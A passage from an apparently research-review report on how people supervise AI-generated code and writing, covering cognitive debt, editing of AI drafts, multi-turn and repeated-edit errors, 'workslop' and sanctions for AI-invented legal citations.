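Companies could also run short of skilled developers without anyone losing skills. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites payroll data showing that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025. AI may account for only part of the fall, because late 2022 was also the end of a hiring boom in technology. The review warns that companies that hire fewer juniors now will have too few senior developers in five to ten years, when they may need more people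 who can check AI's work. The shortage would be worse if juniors also learn less from each task because AI does the difficult parts.

### Cognitive debt

Even a team of skilled developers can gradually lose its understanding of its own software. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) describes this loss as *cognitive debt*. She draws on Peter Naur's idea that a program is more than its code. It is also a "theory" in its developers' minds of what the program does, how the code carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Technical debt is the future work created by messy code and hasty design, but a team can have cognitive debt even when its code is clean.

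Storey saw this in an entrepreneurship course where student teams were building products quickly. After seven or eight weeks, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

One team's experience can't show how much of the problem was due to AI, as student projects also stalled before these tools existed. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey accepts that the problem is old and that no single person needs to understand a whole system, but argues that AI makes the gap in understanding grow faster. Even someone writing messy code by hand has to form some idea of how it works, while someone accepting an agent's code may not.

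Storey also argues that the loss is hard to notice, because the code still works and AI can make people overconfident. The experiments give less reason for concern on this point. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study who thought they understood their code less well tended to score lower, and Oertel and colleagues found a similar relationship. But a team may be worse at judging what it understands than its members are, because each developer can know that they don't understand a module and assume that a colleague does.

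*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. Writers described developers who avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted, and new colleagues who took longer to settle in because nobody could explain earlier decisions. One wrote that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system.

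These accounts show what cognitive debt might look like, but not how common it is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mainly found people who were already worried about it. Teams that have used agents without trouble also have less reason to write about cognitive debt.

### Whether anyone still needs to understand the code

Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. If agents also maintain the code, the work may require less understanding. A student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI could build the program anyway.

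Storey reports that some people in the field think teams often don't need this understanding, much as managers have always had to trust work they couldn't check themselves. An agent can reread the code each time it makes a change and explain any part of it when asked. On this view, remembering how a function works is like remembering a phone number, a skill people gave up without much harm once their phones could store the numbers.

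How much people need to understand also depends on the code. The developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that understanding often doesn't matter for simple features, such as fetching data and displaying it, because someone can try the feature, make a good guess at how it works and glance at the code to confirm. But if the core of an application becomes a black box, its developers can no longer reason about it confidently, and planning new features becomes harder. Some writers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review similarly distinguish throwaway prototypes from software that has to last.

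The main reply is that someone must notice failures and be able to explain them. Suppose a customer in New Zealand complains that the order-history filter lists a purchase from the morning of January 1 under the previous year. It was still December 31 on the shop's server in London. A support worker asks the agent, which replies that the filter correctly uses the date stored on the server. That accurately describes what the filter does, but the filter is wrong because the team had decided to use the customer's time zone. Someone who remembers the decision can recognize the fault and have the agent fix it in minutes, while someone who doesn't may tell the customer that everything is working as intended.

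To catch this fault, a person needs to know what the program should do but doesn't need to have read its code. The team could also have written the decision down where the agent would find it. The example is therefore a better argument for keeping track of intentions than for reading every line.

Understanding the code matters more when the agent can't fix a fault. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop, in which they pasted in an error message, received new code, and got another error. Unless a person knows how the parts fit together well enough to suggest a different place to look, they can only paste in the next error or start investigating from scratch. The agent can explain its code, but someone who has never studied the system will find it hard to tell whether the explanation is right. This concern is consistent with Anthropic's session data, in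 which novices at a task were less likely than others to recover after running into trouble.

The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. Storey doesn't expect everyone to know the implementation in detail and accepts that different people can understand different parts. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users did worst at recognizing their own code, which would matter little if agents did all the maintenance. They were also worse at saying what parts of the code were for, which they would need to know to direct an agent.

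The remaining disagreement is about how often agents will fail in ways that only a person who knows the system can fix, and how much damage each failure will do. The owner of a personal website could reasonably decide never to look at the code, but even one long outage a year in a payment system might justify paying several people to know the system well.

Better agents should make such failures less common, but developers would then get less practice at finding faults, and the faults that still reached them would be the ones the agent couldn't solve. Researchers could test how serious this is by planting faults in systems that agents have maintained for a year and comparing how long teams that do and don't know the code take to repair them.

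## How writers draft and revise with chat assistants

Writers who use chat assistants also have to supervise work they didn't produce, but they can't run tests to check it. How well they supervise it depends on which parts of the writing they hand over and how closely they read the assistant's text.

### From notes to a checked draft

Professionals often need many requests to produce one document. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) describes how 17 people wrote software tutorials with AI help. They asked for sections separately, often more than once, and assembled each tutorial from parts of many answers. Before drafting, one writer collected documentation for the assistant "so that it actually has something to write from", and another told it who the readers would be. The writers then checked the text and added what was missing, such as the company's usual tone. Chat windows make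 rewriting awkward because the writer has to describe each change in words or paste the passage into a new request.

*CoWriter* (2026) reports on logged writing sessions of about an hour, in which the AI could also edit the document. With the standard tool used for comparison, people sent about 17 messages per session, and the AI wrote about 7,000 words. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take 29 of the session's 68 minutes, so people probably skimmed some of it. The AI's average revision added 953 characters, while a person's average revision removed 198. People seem to have done much of their revising by cutting, although sessions varied widely.

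For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. When describing how they thought critically about AI output, 125 mentioned judging it by clear criteria, such as whether the text followed the request, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. One nurse had ChatGPT draft a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 people mentioned checking the sources the AI cited, though others may have done so without saying it.

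Journalists use AI for some of the same steps. In interviews for *On Controlled Change* (2025), journalists in Dutch newsrooms said they used it to summarize large amounts of material and suggest story angles, but found its ideas often lacked depth and detail. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed two American television journalists for four weeks. They used an AI tool to frame and script all six of their short news videos, and said they had to edit "about half" of the scripts for clarity, correctness and smooth language. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) cites research in which professional writers corrected 1,057 AI-written paragraphs. Recurring faults included clichés, redundant explanation and awkward phrasing.

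The most detailed account of AI use at different stages of writing is *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 107 students at British universities and interviews with 12 postgraduates.

| Stage | Students using AI | Most common use among them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | 55% | Getting a general explanation of the topic (54%) |
| Finding sources | 41% | Summarizing articles (61%) |
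| Planning | 46% | Getting an outline to start from (54%) |
| Drafting | 44% | Improving a rough paragraph, then choosing among the suggestions (49%) |
| Reviewing | 43% | Checking grammar and spelling (75%) |

The average student used AI at 2.4 of the five stages, and only 9% of students used it at all five. Bodei and colleagues describe three patterns. Some students used AI early, to explore and understand a topic, and some used it late, to improve their text. Others used it both early and late, to get started quickly and to check the finished work. The patterns overlap considerably. For instance, 57% of the students who used AI for planning also used it for reviewing, compared with 43% of all students.

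Students who kept AI out of their drafting were no less confident in their writing than students who drafted with it, but they cared more about their identity as authors. Professionals may divide the work with AI differently, since their employers usually care more about getting a finished document than about what the writer learns from it.

### Faster writing with little editing

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reported the first large trial of a chat assistant for professional writing. The trial gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second.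 The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Participants earned bonuses for good grades.

People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. People with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher, which Noy and Zhang also report as an 18% gain in quality. Quality rose most among people who had done badly on the first task, while those who had done well kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because 20% of the people with access didn't use it and 10–20% of the comparison group did.

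Most participants changed ChatGPT's text very little. A third of those with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. But those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and they mostly made superficial changes, such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer editing did not get better grades, and ChatGPT's unedited output scored as well as the work of the people who used it.

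The tasks suited this way of working because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. The researchers chose not to test factual accuracy, partly because checking every claim would have cost too much. So a participant who corrected a false statement might have received no credit, and the results can't show whether light editing is safe when the facts matter. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work.

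### How authors edited human and AI abstracts

When people edit AI text only lightly, it could mean that they think the text is good enough, or that they look less for faults because it reads smoothly. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using scientific abstracts.

Researchers chose 45 computer science papers published at leading conferences in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each from extracts of the paper. Then 297 people with a background in the subject each edited three abstracts, with the extracts beside them. They could not use AI for the editing. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the published abstracts or the AI versions, and either told them the source or didn't. Participants received $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their edited abstracts,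 chosen at random.

The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing whether the author had started from human or AI text. They rated how well the edited abstract did justice to the research on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. Any score above 50 counted as a vote to accept.

The amount of editing is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the edited version.

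| Abstract and what the author knew | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When authors didn't know whether AI or a human had written an abstract, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI ones, a statistically significant difference. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68. Authors edited an abstract less when they found it readable, and were more confident that reviewers would accept it. Once Hazra and colleagues accounted for readability, the extra confidence in AI text fell by about half and was no longer significant. Readability is therefore a likely reason for the lighter editing, but the experiment didn't vary it separately from the abstract's source.

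Authors with doctorates, by contrast, edited AI abstracts more than human-written ones. They may have noticed weaknesses that less experienced authors missed. Familiarity with AI tools and trust in them made no clear difference.

The number of characters an author changes is an imperfect measure of care. Correcting "18%" to "81%" in an abstract changes two characters and could matter more than rewriting a sentence. A careful author may also change nothing, just as a careful code reviewer may leave no comments.

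Disclosing the source reduced editing of human abstracts by 62 characters. Hazra and colleagues suggest that authors were reluctant to change text they knew an expert had written. The smaller reduction for AI abstracts could be due to chance, and the difference in editing that remained between human and AI abstracts after disclosure wasn't significant either. The paper's conclusion states that authors edited AI abstracts more when they knew the source, but its averages show that they edited them less. Authors who were willing to use AI for their own writing edited AI abstracts markedly less when they knew the source.

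A label didn't make authors rewrite more, but reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment on code looked longer at sections labeled as AI-generated. These results are compatible because people can read more carefully without changing more. One of the six authors interviewed said, "I still double check anything from AI."

Reviewers accepted edited AI and human abstracts at similar rates, so by this measure it was reasonable for authors to edit AI text lightly. The acceptance rate for AI abstracts was nearly seven percentage points higher when authors were told the text was AI-generated, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). It is hard to explain by the amount of editing, because abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted overall, yet authors who knew they had AI text made fewer edits on average. Their edits may have been better, or the difference may be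 due to chance.

Acceptance is also a limited test because reviewers saw the published abstract but not the paper, so they could miss a false detail that the published abstract didn't mention. In addition, 80% of the authors were students rather than working scientists, and only 56% had a degree with a major or minor in computer science.

### What the keystrokes show

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used the editing program's record of every keystroke to study how authors revised as well as how much. The researchers removed 22 sessions that appeared to involve AI help, which left 869 sessions with about 236,000 edits. They grouped the edits into bursts, which are stretches of continuous work on one part of the text. Authors mainly replaced words in 30% of bursts, added text in 28% and cut it in 23%. The other 19% involved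 restructuring, which means reworking a sentence or more in several ways at once.

To measure the effect, the researchers combined 25 features of the text, such as how quickly a sentence gets to its subject and verb, into five scores. Before editing, the AI abstracts scored better than the human ones on sentence structure and on making clear who does what, but worse on coherence, which includes how well neighboring sentences stay on the same topic. Authors' edits improved individual passages but did not reduce these differences.

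How much a passage improved depended much more on its initial score than on who had written it. Weak passages improved most, especially when authors replaced or cut words, while the strongest tended to get worse. Part of this pattern would appear even if people edited at random, because an unusually low score has more room to rise and a high one has more room to fall. The scores also don't measure accuracy, so an edit that corrected a claim but made the sentence clumsier would count as harmful.

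Disclosing an abstract's source changed how the more educated writers edited it. Among those with at least a master's degree, disclosure reduced the share of restructuring in AI abstracts by 16 percentage points and raised the share of word replacement by 19. It had roughly the reverse effect with human abstracts. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma, with experienced writers unwilling to put effort into text they know is AI-generated. The writers may also have believed that AI's main weakness is its wording. Either way, they did less of the restructuring that might have improved coherence, the AI abstracts' main weakness.

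The researchers also asked two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to edit the original abstracts. Given a list of the qualities to improve, the models raised the weaker abstracts from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. They made the stronger ones slightly more concise but less coherent. When asked to improve a particular phrase or sentence, they often changed the text around it too. They did this less when explicitly told not to, but still too often. A writer who asks for help with one sentence may therefore need to compare the whole passage with the earlier version.

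### Whose text it feels like

A writer can also lose the sense that the text is their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested this in autumn 2025 with 176 people who had at least an undergraduate degree. Each wrote a business email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with suggestions from GPT-4o, which was presented as a writing coach called Emma for the cover letter. The model suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked.

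The researchers measured psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", with four questions about personal ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writers also reported about 0.9 points less mental effort. AI suggestions made up roughly 30% of the finished text.

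Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so some of the drop could be due to the task. A person may feel less attached to a proposal for an assigned product feature than to an email, even when writing both alone. The comparison between two randomly assigned groups is less affected by this problem. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their own writing for the AI to imitate, and they felt 0.43 points more ownership in the assisted tasks than the other half. Without a sample, the AI often used stock phrases about "leveraging expertise", and its text sometimes sounded more confident than the rest of the letter.

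With AI, the writers made fewer edits but took about as long, whereas Noy and Zhang's participants finished faster. Quality was slightly lower for the proposal and not significantly different for the cover letter. The tool's design probably explains much of the contrast with Noy and Zhang's results. Their participants could paste in a complete draft, while these writers had to request each sentence and decide whether to accept it. These writers used a model that was newer than GPT-3.5 but already old by the time of the experiment, so neither trial is a good guide to how much time professionals save with the models of late 2026.

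Ownership and comprehension are different but easy to confuse, because writing something oneself usually increases both. A speechwriter may know every argument in a speech yet feel that it belongs to the politician who delivers it. The transport analyst from the first section could feel proud of a report on late buses that sounds like their own work, yet be unable to explain how the assistant calculated the average delay. Researchers can measure ownership by asking people how they feel, but they have to test what people know to measure comprehension, as they did with students' code.

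Writers' sense of ownership is also a poor guide to quality, which depends on what the text does for its readers. When the AI imitated a writer's style, the writer felt more ownership, even though the AI's share of the text rose by about five percentage points. The imitation had no detectable effect on the quality ratings. Ownership may still matter because people who don't feel responsible for a text may check it less, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

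### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Lee and colleagues asked 319 workers to give real examples of using AI in their jobs and to say whether they had thought critically in each case. The workers said they had in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the result.

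Confidence in AI for the task at hand had the strongest association of the three. Each additional point on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. At that rate, a 60% chance of reporting it would fall to about 43% with one more point of confidence. General trust in AI had no detectable association with reporting critical thinking.

This doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. People are probably most confident in it on simple tasks, which need less thought, and 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Others said they lacked the time or didn't know enough about the subject to judge the answer.

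All of these results are self-reports, so participants may have left out checks they do out of habit or counted a quick glance as an evaluation. Most participants also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking, but Lee and colleagues point out that this could mean either that they thought less or that the same thinking became easier. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes the effect of AI on critical thinking at work as an open question, citing studies that point in both directions.

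Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured performance. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 10 minutes, which felt rushed, or 30, which was enough. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

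The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about how trustworthy they were. With ten minutes, people who had AI from the start did better. Those who had it only for the first third of the time averaged 3.8 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.5, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who started without AI tended to write better essays. The extra time helped them a great deal but did little for those who had started with AI.

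When people had 30 minutes, those who had AI from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. This was true even of people who lost access after ten minutes and then had 20 minutes to read the documents on their own. They may have relied on the chatbot's summaries and seen no reason to go back to the originals. People who got AI only at the end wrote essays that were less one-sided than those written without it, and made about as many arguments.

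Participants' performance differed between the groups, but their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly did, which is a reason for caution about surveys like the one by Lee and colleagues. However, Zhi and colleagues varied access to AI, not confidence in it, so their experiment can't confirm or refute the survey's main result. Their participants were also online workers with no stake in the decision and no expert knowledge of the subject.

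In the survey, some people gave time pressure as a reason for not thinking critically. Because of a daily quota, one sales representative used AI to save time and didn't have "much room to ponder over the result". In the experiment, however, the people who reasoned better with AI from the start were the rushed ones, at least when all the facts they needed were in seven documents the chatbot could read.

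## Unchecked AI text and who pays for it

Most of Noy and Zhang's participants could submit ChatGPT's text with little or no editing because nobody was going to use it. At work, a document usually goes to someone who relies on it, so the reader has to deal with any mistakes the writer misses.

### How errors enter a document

A model may invent an answer when it lacks the information to give a real one. Signal65, an analyst firm, tested this by asking models questions whose answers weren't in the supplied documents. Claude Fable 5.1 invented answers to 0.7% of these questions, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 10.3%. Most questions at work do have an answer in the documents, so invented statements may be much rarer in an ordinary report.

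Mistakes can also arise when a person explains a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into short pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including code, math problems and summaries of about 20 documents. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

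Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The models' best results were only 16% worse than when they got the whole instruction at once, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models often answered before they had all the requirements, made assumptions about the rest, and then built on those early answers. If the transport analyst asks for a summary of late buses and mentions two turns later that school buses don't count, the assistant may add a sentence about school buses without recalculating the average delay.

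The researchers also tried repeating the requirements. The table shows average scores on four tasks that have a clearly correct answer.

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In one full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In one list of short pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
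| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since the models did almost as well when they received the pieces together in a list. But GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received the complete list at the end of a conversation than when it received it at the start. Its earlier answers, which were still in the conversation, seem to have misled it.

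The results for writing varied more. On summaries, GPT-4.1's score halved, from 26.5 to 13.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 31.2 to 24.9. The study didn't cover open-ended writing, where correct answers are harder to define.

Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop for GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks, from over 90% to under 50%.

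Liu and colleagues blame a misunderstanding between user and model rather than the model's ability. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model may take silence as agreement. When another model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's score recovered to about 73%. They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because vague messages leave out information that no model can recover. This is convincing for the early turns, but by the last turn the user has supplied all the missing information, and a better model could in principle use it.

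Real users may correct a wrong assumption, which would reduce the loss, or change their minds halfway through, which Laban expects would increase it. On a different test of long conversations, Scale Labs found almost no progress between GPT-5 (63.19) and GPT-5.1 (63.41), although Gemini models had nearly doubled their score over several generations. All of these models now have successors, so the size of the problem in late 2026 is uncertain.

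### Repeated edits to the same document

A model can also damage text that was correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with edits that can be undone. In one test, a model had to split a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files again in a new session. If the model made no mistakes, the result would match the original.

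The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits in total, on real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and music notation. Nobody checked the documents between edits. Software then scored how closely the content matched the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower a recipe's score, for example, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would not.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe error by then |
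|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

After 20 edits, scores fell by an average of 50% across the 19 models in the study, and by about 25% for the best three. The score gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

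About 80% of the damage came from severe errors, each of which lowered the score by at least ten points within one pair of edits. Someone who finds the first few edits perfect therefore can't assume that the rest will be. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reader is less likely to notice a wrong amount in the accounts than a missing section.

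Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) and 60 on documents ten times as long. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Basic tools for editing files and running code lowered the final scores of the four models tested with them by an average of six points.

Few people would request 20 large edits without looking at the document, as the benchmark did, and half of those edits only reversed the previous one. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to the discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialized tools, but gives no figures. Microsoft employs the researchers and sells such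 systems, so it has an interest in both points. Models were also improving quickly. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested only models, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. Two studies of editing in Microsoft Word also tested people. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set 642 tasks, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart and labeling it. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87% of them, three human participants averaged 83%, and Codex with GPT-5.6 passed 67%. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to restore lost formatting. When the instructions listed every change, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded 63% of the time and people 50%. When they had to work out the right format from the rest of the document, Claude Code succeeded 41% of the time and people 34%.

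These tasks were much shorter than a chain of 20 edits, but the results suggest that the best agents can make a single edit in Word about as reliably as people. At a pass rate of 87%, someone who requests ten such edits should still expect about one to fail, and that failure may not be visible. In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent types bullet characters instead of creating a proper list. The page looks right, and the problem appears only when a coworker tries to change the list.

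### Why the sender misses errors

Readers often take clumsy or vague wording as a sign that the writer doesn't know the subject. AI text has fewer of these signs, because a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. This may help explain why authors in Hazra and colleagues' experiment edited AI abstracts more lightly.

Checking can also take longer than writing. An assistant can produce a sentence with a citation in a few seconds, but to check it, the sender has to find the source, read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the sentence. If that takes ten minutes, a report with 12 citations needs two hours of checking. People who write without an assistant usually spend much of that time too, because they read a source before they cite it. People who use an assistant can finish the report without reading the sources.

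Suppose the transport analyst sends the report on late buses to five colleagues. In the middle column below, the analyst doesn't check the assistant's draft, which gives a wrong average delay and doesn't list the routes it covers. Each colleague needs ten extra minutes to understand it, and one spends another 30 minutes tracing the wrong figure.

| Minutes spent | Written by hand | AI draft, unchecked | AI draft, checked |
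|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Analyst checks the draft | – | 0 | 25 |
| Five colleagues read | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| One colleague traces the error | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 160 | 105 |

Sending the unchecked draft saves the analyst an hour but takes up 80 minutes of the colleagues' time, so the group spends 20 minutes more than if the analyst had written the report by hand. Checking the draft would take the analyst 25 minutes and save the colleagues 80. The analyst may still skip it, especially if nobody complains. Similarly, in software, developers write code faster and reviewers get more work.

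Not every unchecked draft causes this much trouble. If a draft is sound, skipping the check brings the total down to 80 minutes. With these numbers, checking every draft saves the group time only if more than about 31% of unchecked drafts would cause the trouble in the table (25 ÷ 80). A team could therefore save time on average by not checking. But this calculation includes only time, and the case for checking is much stronger if the wrong figure could lead the manager to cut a bus route.

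### Low-effort AI documents at work

In 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received some in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that an estimated 15.4% of all the work people received was workslop, and that 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time.

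The largest share of workslop (40%) came from coworkers, and 18% went from staff to their managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Managers also sent it to their staff, who may find it hard to send back. Fortune (2025) quotes a project manager who received poor work from a supervisor, felt uncomfortable asking her to redo it, and took on the extra work instead.

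BetterUp puts the cost at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. It assumes that 40% of them are affected and that each loses time worth $186 a month:

4,000 employees × $186 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million

Most of this cost would probably exist without AI. Liebscher, a member of the survey team, says in AB, a magazine for accountants, that the two hours are about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If every minute costs the same, the extra 20 minutes account for only about $1.5 million of the $9 million. The sender may also save more time than the recipient loses. For example, if the sender saves 30 minutes and only one recipient has to deal with the result, together they save 10 minutes.

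All of these figures depend on people's memories and guesses. Respondents had to judge whether AI had produced a document, and they may have blamed AI for poor work a colleague wrote alone or overlooked AI text that was good. The 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how often documents written with AI are poor. To estimate the extra 20 minutes, respondents had to imagine how long the same work would have taken them if the sender hadn't used AI, and METR's trials show how badly people can misjudge such comparisons. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, which gives it a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

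### Invented citations in court

Court cases are firmer evidence of individual errors, because someone has looked up the citations and a judge has ruled on them. They also show who checked the citations when the sender didn't.

In New York, a lawyer submitted filings with false citations generated by AI, and a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. They had already tried to collect from him directly, and the judge noted that he had given them the "runaround". The order shifted the recipients' costs to the sender, but only after more work for them and the court. Colleagues who receive a bad report rarely have any way to recover their time.

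Colleagues don't always catch AI errors when they review a document. In a Delaware case, three lawyers shared responsibility for a brief that cited legal authorities invented by AI. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three had violated the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

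Errors are harder to spot when the source is real. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. When told the quotations didn't exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. To correct the account, someone would have had to read the decisions and compare them with the argument. The lawyer also headed his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and didn't sanction the firm.

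Sometimes both sides in a legal case rely too much on AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

It isn't always clear whether AI caused an error. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) describes a workplace retaliation appeal in which the court sanctioned a lawyer for fake citations and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, but only suspected that AI had generated the citations.

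These cases can't show how often lawyers who use AI make such errors. If a lawyer finds invented citations in a draft and deletes them before filing, nobody outside the firm learns that AI helped write the brief. A growing number of cases could mean that lawyers are becoming careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started to look for invented citations.

Law is also unusual because the opposing side has a strong reason to check every citation and courts publish many of their rulings. Readers of an internal report may not have the motive or time to check its sources. If they act on an invented figure and never find out, the error goes unrecorded, as careful use of AI does.

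## Practices that keep people engaged, and how well they work

A court can fine a lawyer for invented citations only after the lawyer has filed them. Teams can try to prevent such failures earlier by changing what information an agent gets before it starts, how people accept its output, what reviewers see, or who is responsible for the result. Researchers have tested some of these practices in experiments, but others are only proposals.

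### Instruction files for agents

Many projects keep a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents read before they start work. It may describe how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. The online shop's file could include the rule that any date a customer sees must use the customer's time zone. Developers would not have to repeat the rule in each session, and a reviewer could look it up.

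In August 2026, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined whether projects with such files maintained better code quality after adopting agents. They built a classifier to recognize instruction files and other AI settings, using 441 private repositories from 27 companies, and applied it to the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, about 182 had at least one such file and about 214 had none. They used difference-in-differences to compare both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

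| Average change after adopting agents | No instruction files | Instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
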